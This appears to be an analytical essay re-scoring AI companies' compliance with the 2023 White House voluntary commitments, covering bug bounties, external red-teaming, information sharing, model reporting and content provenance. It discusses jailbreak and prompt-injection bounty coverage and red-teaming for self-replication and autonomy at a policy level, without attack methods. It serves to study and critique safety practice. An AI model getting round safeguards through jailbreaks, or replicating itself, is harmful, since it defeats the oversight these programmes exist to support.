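To justify OpenAI's points, the scorers wrote that it had launched a bug bounty for its systems and had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". For both claims, they cited only the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published when it launched the bounty on 11 April 2023. A launch announcement is a strange source for an expansion, and this one came three months before the pledges.

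The terms of the bounty contradict the second reason. They put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope", as quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*. OpenAI would not reward, for example, jailbreaks or getting the model to explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. The only exception was for problems that also had a directly verifiable security effect on a service the bounty covered.

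SC Media's coverage at the time gave the exclusion a separate heading. It also reported that OpenAI had paid rewards for 14 vulnerabilities on the first day, with an average payment of $1,287.50, so the bounty was active for ordinary security flaws.

In a passage quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It asked people to report these issues through a separate form and offered no bounty for them.

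This is a fair point about how models work. A programmer can usually fix a faulty login page for good. But if a developer trains a model to refuse one jailbreak, a slightly different prompt may still succeed, so a company that paid for each prompt could pay for the same weakness hundreds of times. A narrower bounty can avoid this problem by paying only for jailbreaks that work across many harmful questions, as Anthropic's later did. Whatever the merits of the April argument, OpenAI signed a pledge in July that named unsafe behaviours as an example of the weaknesses to reward. It published the same wording on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

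These terms are from the launch, more than a year and a half before the rubric study's cut-off. OpenAI seems unlikely to have changed them in between, because Stein-Perlman described the same exclusion a year after the pledge, the scorers cited nothing later, and OpenAI's public bounties still exclude jailbreaks.

So Stein-Perlman was right about what the bounty covered. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the pledge gave companies two options. The phrase about unsafe behaviours appears only in the first, on new bounties. The second requires only that companies include "AI systems" in an existing bounty. When OpenAI signed, its bounty already covered security flaws in services such as ChatGPT, which is an AI system, so on a literal reading the company already met the pledge.

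Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the pledge's wording requires little, saying that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". He thought that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the pledge, although they too excluded jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. He judged OpenAI more harshly, presumably because its bounty excluded nearly everything about the model's behaviour, while Google and Meta paid for reports of some attacks on the model, such as extracting its training data.

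The literal reading fits poorly with the purpose of the pledge, which opens with the statement that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming. A bounty that excludes dangerous behaviour does little to find the weaknesses the red team missed. But the White House wrote the looser option into the pledge, and companies were entitled to use it.

On this evidence, OpenAI should have one point instead of two. It did not meet the criterion for a new bounty, which requires rewards for reporting model vulnerabilities and safety issues. It arguably deserves the other point, for including an AI system in an existing bounty, although not for the reason the scorers gave.

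| Decision on OpenAI | OpenAI's total | Pledge average | Companies meeting either option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both points (published) | 25 (83.3%) | 34.4% | 8 |
| One point | 24 (80.0%) | 31.3% | 8 |
| No points | 23 (76.7%) | 28.1% | 7 |

With one point, OpenAI would share first place in the company totals with Anthropic. With none, it would tie with Google for second.

Microsoft's point for a new bounty may have a similar problem. If its AI bounty excluded jailbreaks and misuse, as Stein-Perlman said, it is doubtful that the program rewarded reports of "safety issues" as the criterion requires. The case is weaker than the one against OpenAI, because a bounty can exclude both and still cover other flaws in a model.

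### Most vendors leave out jailbreaks

The line that OpenAI drew in 2023 between security flaws and bad behaviour is common in the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists and left out those that only put a chatbot on their website.

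The researchers searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the files that websites use to publish security contacts. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. The other 64% had some kind of reporting channel, while 72% of Fortune 100 companies have a bug bounty. The gap in bug bounties is probably wider than those eight percentage points, because the 64% includes AI companies that publish only a contact address.

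Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers worked out how often each type of flaw was in scope:

| Type of flaw | What it means | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copying a model by studying its answers | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs altered to fool a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material that a model reads | 71% |
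| Harmful output | Dangerous or offensive content | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | Getting round a model's safeguards | 27% |
| Hallucination | Made-up answers | 17% |

These percentages presumably refer only to the policies that take a position on each flaw. They cannot refer to all 264 companies, since most never mention AI in their policies.

The flaws near the top of the table resemble traditional security problems, in which an attacker steals something or takes control of a system. The flaws in the lower half involve the model giving a user something it should not. Companies have long experience with the first kind, and it is easier to agree on whether an attack succeeded than on whether an answer was harmful enough to deserve a payment.

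But the excluded flaws tend to be the ones that cause public trouble. Piao and colleagues matched the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures and found that most involved content safety. The companies' policies, like academic research on AI security, concentrate on technical attacks. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it probably contains more offensive chatbot answers than quiet data thefts. Even so, a bounty that excludes harmful output leaves out a large share of known problems.

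The researchers divided the companies into three groups. The 17% they called "proactive", typically model developers, state which AI flaws they accept reports of and which they do not. Another 44% are "silent" about AI, and the remaining 39% are "restrictive", meaning they either reject reports about AI or have no channel for them. A proactive company's policy is not necessarily generous, since a company can qualify by clearly excluding jailbreaks.

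In the rubric study, half of the signatories included AI in a bounty, while fewer than a fifth of the AI companies in the larger sample even mentioned AI flaws in their policies. But the signatories include many of the largest developers, which would probably have been ahead of the average without any pledge.

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, 2026), a conference poster presented in June 2026, covers the same 264 companies as the 2025 study. It presents that study again without collecting new measurements, so the unchanged figures cannot show whether policies have improved.

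### Current bounties for jailbreaks and misuse

A few developers now pay for some of the flaws that OpenAI excluded in 2023, usually through small programmes with restricted entry.

Anthropic has gone furthest. In May 2025 it started a new round of its bounty for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many questions instead of just one. *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reports that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified jailbreak in a high-risk area.

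The maximum has since risen to $35,000, according to a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. To win, a participant must get the model to answer a fixed set of harmful biology questions. This helps with OpenAI's old objection by giving the company a clear test of success and a reason to pay for a general weakness instead of a single prompt. Participants must apply or be invited, show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

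OpenAI now has a public bounty for safety problems, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, alongside the one for security. It still excludes jailbreaks. It may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2023, but some safety problems now qualify for payment.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in GPT-5. According to the forum post, a recent one covers only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It lasts about three months, and participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

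Google and Meta had made less progress by July 2025. Google's bounty covered attacks on its models such as prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, but the Future of Life Institute found that it still excluded jailbreaks. Meta's covered only privacy and security. Stein-Perlman had described much the same gaps a year earlier.

Under the rubric study's criteria, OpenAI would now have a good claim to the point for a new bounty, though it did not deserve that point on the evidence from 2023. The private campaigns are harder to score because the criterion requires that outsiders can take part and that the public can judge what the bounty does, which is difficult under a non-disclosure agreement. The scorers accepted Anthropic's invite-only programme in 2024, so they would probably accept these campaigns too.

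Companies have good reasons to restrict such programmes, since a working method for getting biological weapons advice out of a model is dangerous in itself, and a company would want to know who has it. But the restrictions also exclude people who find a jailbreak by accident or while no campaign is running. OpenAI still has no standing public bounty for jailbreaks.

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside these programmes may also be taking a legal risk. Gleave and colleagues point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies. Safe harbour promises may not apply, because they often cover only security programmes that exclude jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who argue that companies' policies suppress outside reporting because researchers may fear legal reprisal.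 Neither of the rubric study's two indicators covers legal protection, so a company can get full marks without offering researchers any.

The pledge also treats each company separately, although a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes researchers who report a flaw to one developer and leave other affected companies unaware. It proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers, and a central organisation to pass reports to every affected company. A related conference presentation, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, lists the lack of a reporting culture as an obstacle, along with missing infrastructure and legal protection.

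The pledge does not require companies to fix the flaws that outsiders report. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release for many of the leading developers, so he has better access than almost any other outside researcher. In his experience, developers listen, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, decide when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

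## Scores on the other six pledges

Average scores on the other six pledges range from 35% to 92%. This table shows the points used to calculate each average, counted from the individual scores that Wang and colleagues reported.

| Pledge | Points | Average | Companies with full marks | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Provenance | 59 of 64 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| 6. Public reporting | 72 of 112 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
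| 7. Research on societal risks | 35 of 64 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Information sharing | 34 of 64 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| 1. Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% | 0 | 5 |

Red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges have the same score, 35%, and outside reporting of flaws scores 34%. The order of the three means little, because one more point for a bug bounty would have put outside reporting ahead of the other two.

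### Red-teaming against the full list of risks

Anthropic and OpenAI earned all three red-teaming points. No other company earned the point for coverage, which requires red-teaming in all five areas on the White House's list. Some came much closer than others, according to the scorers' notes.

| Company | Areas the scorers found missing |
|---|---|
| Google | System interaction and tool use |
| Microsoft | Self-replication and model autonomy |
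| Amazon, Meta | Self-replication; system interaction and tool use |
| Nvidia | Several, including CBRN and cyber capabilities |

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and Meta by July 2024, when he told Transformer that neither company appeared to test whether its models could replicate themselves. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company does not specifically test for self-replication but does assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

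Meta's argument has some merit, since a model would probably need hacking skills to copy itself onto other people's computers. But the White House lists cyber capabilities and self-replication separately, so a test for one does not cover the other. Meta's zero is also more reliable than most in the rubric study, because the company confirmed the gap in its reply.

Microsoft's zero is less certain. The scorers based it on PyRIT, Microsoft's published toolkit for red-teaming generative models, but the toolkit doesn't show which tests Microsoft ran on its flagship, Phi-4. Microsoft could also argue that it never promised to red-team Phi-4, since the July 2023 text does not cover small models behind the industry frontier.

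The scorers' notes don't fully support Anthropic's point. The scorers wrote that Anthropic red-teamed its models for national security, CBRN, and trust and safety risks, but they didn't mention self-replication or tool use, the two areas over which they denied Amazon and Meta the point. They did find results on autonomous replication in the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted them under public reporting. But none of their notes on Anthropic mentions tool use, the only area Google lacked. The scorers therefore treated Google more strictly than Anthropic, unless Anthropic's documents contain evidence that the notes leave out.

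OpenAI's point is the better documented of the two, because the scorers found all the listed areas in the report on its flagship, o1. But full marks do not mean that OpenAI always tests thoroughly. Transformer cited a Washington Post article that said OpenAI rushed its internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, through in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." None of the three red-teaming indicators covers how long or how carefully a company tests.

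### A public event and hired experts

Eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned it only by taking part in the Generative Red Team Challenge, a public event in August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas.

The event drew 2,244 people to test language models from eight developers, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. CyberScoop reported that over three days they tried to make the models stereotype people, produce political misinformation, reveal stored credit card numbers and explain how to put someone under surveillance. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of this kind.

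A crowd that large can find problems that a few specialists would miss. But the event is weak evidence that these four companies kept their pledge to have a detailed red-teaming regime, drawing on independent experts, for every major new model in scope.

The first problem is that all four companies signed in September 2023, after the event. In May, before any pledges existed, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) had already named Nvidia and Stability AI as participants and Scale AI as the provider of the testing platform.

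The participants also could not have tested most of the models the study scored. Cohere's Command R+, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 all came out in 2024. Stable Diffusion is also an image generator, and the event was for language models.

Scale AI built the platform on which participants tested other companies' models, but it did not supply a model itself. Under the indicator for coverage of risks, the scorers gave Scale AI no credit for red-teaming OpenAI's GPT-4, presumably because GPT-4 is not Scale AI's model. The same reasoning would rule out credit for building the platform.

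If providing a platform was enough, Microsoft should have received the point too. Business Wire and NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* both report "participation from Microsoft" in the event, and CyberScoop counts Microsoft among the nine labs whose models were tested. The scorers gave Microsoft a zero because it was unclear whether outside experts had red-teamed its models, and their note does not mention the event. The point would have raised Microsoft's total to 23, the same as Google's.

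IBM and Inflection arguably came closer to what the pledge describes. IBM worked with an outside company to red-team its flagship Granite models, and Inflection commissioned outside experts. Neither scored the point, because the criterion requires a description of what the external red team did and neither company gave one. These zeros follow the written rule, but the rule gives more credit for a well-publicised event than for a private contract with specialists.

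Removing the four points that rest on the event alone would lower the red-teaming average from 35% to 27%. Giving points to IBM and Inflection instead would bring it back up to 31%.

### Sharing information through forums

All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum through the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The point was easy to earn, since the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations, and NIST's list of members includes the Boeing Company, Baylor College of Medicine and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. The low standard came from the White House, which gave a NIST framework as an example of the shared standards it had in mind, so a NIST consortium fits the pledge almost perfectly.

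Seven companies earned a further point because their forum shares information on risks. To award it, the scorers required a forum that restricts who can join and exchanges sensitive information, and they found no evidence that the consortium did so. This requirement goes beyond the pledge. The White House wrote only that the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of such information, so a company whose forum never shares it has not broken a promise.

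Six of the seven are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each received two points on this pledge for its membership. The evidence for those twelve points was weak at the time. The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off. Members may have exchanged information informally before then, and the Forum had been mandated since its founding to set up ways to do so. But the scorers cited only membership in their notes, and for most members they wrote only that the Forum "shares information as desired". Without the twelve points, the average for information sharing would fall from 53% to 34%.

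The seventh company, Stability AI, got its point for commitments to share information about child sexual abuse material. Those commitments should probably have earned no point under the standard that the scorers applied to Meta's stated intention to protect its model weights.

IBM and Salesforce got points for sharing information with other companies through the AI Alliance. These points are also doubtful, because the criterion requires companies to share information that is not public. The scorers rejected Adobe's membership of a provenance coalition and Inflection's involvement with the Partnership on AI because they saw no sign of private sharing in either. Their notes on IBM and Salesforce contain no sign of it in the AI Alliance.

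### Sharing information with the government

Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested advanced models, access to new models before and after release.

The criterion calls for a "sustained and proactive mechanism" for sharing information that is not public, with AI safety as its main purpose. This ruled out many other contacts with officials:

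- **Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI** sell or provide services to the federal government, but they did not disclose what they tell it about their models.
- **Nvidia** contributed to a national AI research programme and worked with the defence research agency DARPA on identifying AI-generated images.
- **Google** mentioned conferences and other meetings without making clear whether it shared anything private.
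- **Inflection** answered the British government's questions before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the scorers found no evidence that it shared non-public information.

The scorers were right not to count a sales contract as safety reporting. But the indicator requires a sustained mechanism for sharing information, which is much more than the companies' promise to "work toward" sharing it. The average score of 13% partly reflects that difference.

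### What has become of the channels

NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025. It is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. A new name does not end the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but anyone scoring the pledge again would need evidence that the two companies still share their models under those agreements.

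On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its purpose, with an emphasis on measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. Its work now includes promoting American AI technology. Existing members can stay without reapplying but must sign an amendment accepting the new scope (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*).

Membership may no longer earn a point, because the criterion requires a forum "dedicated to" standards and best practices for frontier AI safety, and that is no longer the consortium's main aim. But several of its six task groups still do relevant work. One is drafting standards for testing AI systems, another is writing templates for documenting models, and NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. A scorer who looked at the work instead of the name could reasonably still give the point.

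The decision would matter most for Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Palantir. Their only point for information sharing came from membership of the consortium, so they would score 0% on the pledge without it.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel has become more substantial. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum has used this information to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

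This would be much better evidence for the members' two points than membership alone. But it is the Forum's own account and does not show how much each company shared, so a member that only reads what others send would look the same as one that reports every jailbreak it finds. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and to build more channels with governments, but for now the agreement does little for the ten signatories outside it.

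### Product descriptions and test results

Companies did much better at describing their models than at publishing what they had found when testing them.

| Public reporting indicator | Companies with the point |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies earned 86% of the points on the first four indicators, which a company could largely meet with ordinary product documentation. They earned 35% on the last three, the same as for red-teaming. The zeros for safety evaluations are partly due to the scorers' rule that only tests for severe risks count, but the scorers had no such rule for the other two indicators.

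Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI got the point for publishing the results of adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they tested their models but, according to the scorers, did not report the results. The companies had promised to publish both their procedures and their results. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer in 2024 that even when companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results".

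The scorers gave Apple a zero for adversarial testing, but under safety evaluations they wrote that Apple had reported its model's response rate to adversarial prompts. Measuring that rate is a form of adversarial testing, so Apple seems to have published at least some results. A point for them would raise Apple's score from 4 to 5 out of 30.

Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points for public reporting. Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia earned six each, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft earned five each. Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum came closest to its members on this pledge, if we exclude provenance, where the outside companies received most of their points by default.

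One likely reason is that some of these companies publish their model weights. The seven companies whose flagship weights are public (Cohere, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI) earned every available point on the first four indicators, while the seven that keep theirs private earned 75%. Developers that let others download a model have a practical reason to explain what it is for and where it fails, usually in a model card. On the three indicators about risks and test results, the companies with public weights scored lower than the others, at 33% compared with 48%.

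### OpenAI's two missed points

OpenAI missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses. The zero for appropriate uses is reasonable, because OpenAI's usage policies describe what people may not do with its models but not what the models are suited to. Adobe, Apple and Inflection also missed this point. But the standard was low. Palantir passed because its website describes many uses for its platform, and OpenAI might have passed too if the scorers had looked beyond its usage policies.

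The zero for limitations is harder to justify. The scorers acknowledged that the report on o1 "details a number of safety challenges", but they wanted a comprehensive description of the model's limitations. Their written criterion requires only that the limitations be specific to the company's model rather than to AI in general. Cohere passed by listing the languages its model supports, and Google passed with a short section at the end of its Gemini report.

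The scorers gave OpenAI a point for reporting societal risks, but their reasoning is questionable. They cited OpenAI's assessment of CBRN risks and of the model's effects on different industries and occupations. Meta had published tests for CBRN, cybersecurity and child safety risks, but they gave it a zero on the grounds that these are not societal risks such as fairness and bias. Effects on jobs may count as a societal risk, but CBRN results should not have helped OpenAI if they did not help Meta.

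Giving OpenAI a point for limitations would raise its total to 26, and removing its doubtful point for a new bug bounty would return it to 25. The published total may therefore be about right, even though some of the scoring decisions behind it are wrong.

### Marking AI-made sound and images

The 92% average for provenance is misleading because the half of the companies that don't make audio or images got all four points by default. The other eight are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues report an average of 83.9% for these eight, which matches 26 of 31 points if Amazon's default point for audio is left out. This is still the highest average for any pledge.

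These companies mainly use two methods. One is to attach signed metadata, a record of where a file came from, which people can check with a separate tool. Adobe, Microsoft and others follow a common standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The other is to hide a signal, called a watermark, in the sound or image itself, as Google's SynthID does and as Meta's AudioSeal does for AI-generated speech. Metadata can carry more information, but it can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a website re-encodes the file. A watermark is harder to remove by accident.

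The shared standard probably helps explain the high scores. Six of the eight companies sit on C2PA's steering committee. Amazon's seat earned it the point for working on a common technical framework, and the standard gave several others a ready-made way to mark and check content. No other pledge came with a technical standard that companies could adopt.

Stability AI got three of four points, missing the one for marking audio. Two of the three, for marking images and for a detection tool, were based on the same evidence, which was that it had built C2PA's metadata into the service that developers use to generate images. The metadata clearly marks the images. Anyone with a C2PA reader could use it to check them, but it is less clear that adding the metadata amounts to developing a detection tool.

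Apple got none of the four points. The scorers found that it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata but found no evidence that it had. They found nothing relevant on audio, detection tools or shared standards, and Apple was not a member of C2PA.

The scorers were more generous with Meta than with Apple. Meta got the point for a detection tool because it "mentions building tools" to identify markers in images. Meta's unfinished tool and Apple's planned labels perhaps deserved the same treatment, with both accepted or both rejected.

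Apple could also argue that part of the pledge did not apply to it. The exemption for the default voices of AI assistants would cover Siri, and the White House also exempted content that is "readily distinguishable from reality". Apple's image generator, Image Playground, makes pictures in cartoon and illustration styles that few people would mistake for photographs. On this reading, Apple should have received default points for marking audio and images, and probably for a detection tool. Its total would rise from 4 to 7 and would still be the lowest.

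The exemption does not cover the fourth indicator. Companies also promised "more generally" to work with others on a framework for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content. Apple had the resources to take part, so its zero on this indicator is fair regardless of how realistic its images look.

### Research on societal risks

Under the seventh pledge, twelve companies got the point for AI safety research, eleven for protecting children, ten for advancing privacy, and only two for empowering trust and safety teams. Google was the only company to get all four points.

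Some of these scores are debatable. OpenAI got its point for safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, a company policy for managing dangerous capabilities rather than research in the usual sense. Anthropic got a zero for privacy because no relevant evidence was found, while OpenAI got the point for documents explaining how it tries to limit personal information in its training data and its models' answers. Anthropic has probably published something comparable that the search may have missed.

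### Society's greatest challenges and citizens' understanding

Nine companies got the point for using AI on society's greatest challenges. The criterion excludes work done for commercial gain, and Amazon got a zero because its services for drug developers and energy companies were commercial. But Palantir got the point for a partnership in which an energy company uses its software. The note on its score says the partnership supports the move to green energy, but doesn't explain how it differs from an ordinary sale. Anthropic scored 0% on the whole pledge, though it had the second-highest total of any company.

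Eight companies got the point for education and training. None got the third point, for helping citizens understand AI, because the scorers set four conditions. An initiative must:

- aim to improve citizens' understanding of AI;
- teach people something, and not only ask for their opinions;
- cover all four subjects named in the pledge, which are the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of AI;
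- continue over time instead of happening once.

Several companies met some of these conditions. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, and Meta invited randomly selected members of the public to discuss how chatbots should behave. The scorers rejected both projects because they collected opinions without teaching people about the technology. Microsoft hosted a series in which the comedian Trevor Noah discussed how AI could help with global problems, but the scorers considered this a one-time event.

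OpenAI and Microsoft came closest with their $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which supports AI education for voters and vulnerable communities. The scorers rejected it because its description mentioned understanding only AI's capabilities. They discussed the fund in their notes on OpenAI but not in those on Microsoft, although the companies launched it together.

The third condition has a basis in the text, because the White House joined the four subjects with "and". But requiring one initiative to cover all four is demanding, since a company could cover the nature of AI in one programme and its limitations in another. The scorers added the fourth condition themselves. That condition is sensible for a promise to educate the public, but the pledge only commits companies to helping citizens understand the technology.

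A more lenient scorer could have accepted the fund, since it is hard to teach voters about AI without discussing its limitations or effects. Crediting both companies for it would have raised the pledge's average from 35% to 40%. Leaving the indicator out would raise the average to 53%, the same as for information sharing. The pledge therefore ranks near the bottom because of one indicator, which no company met.

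## Watchdog trackers and companies' own progress pages

Others judged the companies without counting points. Zach Stein-Perlman did so through AI Lab Watch, a website he launched in April 2024 to record what AI developers were doing about safety. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the site as unfunded, independent of any organisation and entirely his own work.

### A list of promises with no scores

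A month after the launch, Stein-Perlman announced a page on the site that lists AI companies' commitments. He wanted it to cover any promise relevant to safety and extreme risks, plus others he thought notable, so its scope is much wider than the White House pledges. He asked readers to tell him what was missing. The AI Lab Watch announcement describes the list as "not connected to the scorecard" on the site, so adding a promise to the list does not change a company's score.

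When Stein-Perlman released a new version of the scorecard, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw it as a collection of information (Stein-Perlman, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). He cared more about companies making their promises public. In the announcement of the list, he argued that a company with a good safety practice should say so and show that it follows it, because this makes the company more likely to continue and may lead others to copy the practice. He also wanted companies to distinguish between explaining their plans and making binding commitments.

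He gave his verdicts on the White House pledges in words, comparing the text of a pledge with what a company appeared to be doing, as in his criticism of OpenAI's bug bounty. This works well when the mismatch is plain, but without written criteria it is hard to predict how he would judge a borderline case or check that he would judge two companies by the same standard.

Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it over to someone else. On his forum profile, he now lists the site as previous work and says he is researching donation opportunities (Stein-Perlman).

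### Most pledges met, and an average of 53%

In July 2024, Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC similarly thought the companies had the "trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through.

"Most companies, most commitments" is compatible with the rubric study's average of 53%, though it sounds more favorable, partly because the two describe different groups. The companies Stein-Perlman discussed with Transformer (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta) all signed in July 2023, and the seven July signatories average 69% in the rubric study. The companies that lower the overall average, such as Apple and Stability AI, do not appear in the article.

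The other reason is that Stein-Perlman counted whole pledges, while the rubric study counts parts of them. The next table applies three definitions of a "met" pledge to Wang and colleagues' scores, with default points included. Each company made eight pledges, so the July signatories have 56 in total and all sixteen companies have 128.

| What counts as meeting a pledge | Seven July signatories | All sixteen companies |
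|---|---|---|
| At least one point | 51 of 56 (91%) | 98 of 128 (77%) |
| At least half the points | 44 of 56 (79%) | 71 of 128 (55%) |
| Every point | 16 of 56 (29%) | 24 of 128 (19%) |

The July signatories met nearly all their pledges under the loosest definition of compliance, but fewer than a third under the strictest. Stein-Perlman uses "technically" in a sense close to the loosest definition, as his lenient reading of the bug bounty pledge suggests.

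The two also treat missing disclosures differently. A company that publishes nothing about its insider threat programme scores zero in the rubric study, whereas Stein-Perlman's criticisms in the article concern things that companies appeared to be doing wrong or leaving out. Readers therefore can't reliably use the 53% to estimate the share of promises kept, or his statement to judge how much the companies can prove.

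### Companies' own accounts

Wang and colleagues list eight companies that have published or discussed what they did about the pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. These eight average 20 points out of 30, and the other eight average 12.

Most of that gap reflects which companies wrote accounts. Six of the eight that did are the Frontier Model Forum members, which scored highest anyway. The other two, Inflection and Salesforce, average 13 points, barely more than the companies without an account. An account seems to do little for a company's score unless it contains the details the scorers were looking for.

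The scorers also rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had fulfilled the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted this material under public reporting but not under information sharing, because it was already public.

Meta's reading is possible, since the second pledge does not say that the information must be private, but it would make that pledge largely redundant, because the sixth already requires companies to publish reports on their models. The second pledge also mentions attempts to get round safeguards, which a company might tell its competitors about long before it told the public. The rejection had little effect on Meta's score, because Meta earned three of the four points anyway, two of them through its Forum membership.

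Salesforce's claim that its bug bounty fulfilled the fourth pledge was weaker, because a bounty against AI-powered cyber threats might cover only ordinary software and none of the company's own models.

Wang and colleagues object to such claims because a company that declares itself compliant without evidence undermines the commitments as a whole. The objection seems right, but companies' accounts of their own progress are still useful. Without Salesforce's account, the scorers might never have known about its 21 red-teaming exercises, and outsiders could not have argued about whether its bounty counted.

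### Anthropic's page and the missing pledges

Wang and colleagues hold up Anthropic's page for tracking its voluntary commitments as a model. They praise it for listing every commitment, matching commitments to actions, and showing where promises made to different governments overlap. They add that this does not establish whether Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 pledges from this page, by then renamed the Transparency Hub. The news site People of Color in Tech covered the report on 6 March in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Besides the commitments named in that headline, the deleted text included the promise to share information on managing AI risks. A separate set of commitments on AI-generated sexual images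 stayed on the page.

The timing looked suspicious because President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI about six weeks earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the deletion "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix and still followed the pledges. People of Color in Tech took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, though Clark does not say so in the words it quotes.

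Anthropic later restored the pledges to the page, and the version updated on 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. Reports that the company had removed them were accurate, but it would be wrong to say that it abandoned them.

However, the August version does not connect the pledges to any action. Nearly every section ends with a line of "related commitments", such as the G7 code of conduct or the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, but none of these lines includes the 2023 White House pledges. The same is true of the version that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026. The company says its commitments overlap considerably, which may be why it saw no need to tag them all. But a reader who wants to know what Anthropic did about one of the eight pledges has to work it out alone, even though Wang and colleagues praised the page for making that task easier.

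The page would still help anyone scoring Anthropic again. The company missed six points in the rubric study, and the 2026 version has evidence relevant to at least three of them:

- **Society's greatest challenges.** Anthropic has a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, which includes work on vaccines and treatments for diseases such as polio. This would very likely earn the point.
- **Education and training.** With the organisation Teach For All, Anthropic offers AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries. It is less clear that this meets the scorers' condition that an initiative be open to all students and workers.
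- **Privacy.** Customers can opt out of having their data used for training. The scorers had found no relevant evidence on privacy, so even this modest measure might be enough.

A new scorer would also have to reconsider the point Anthropic received by default on the indicator for marking audio. The company now offers spoken output, so the indicator may now apply, though the exemption for the default voices of AI assistants may still cover that output.

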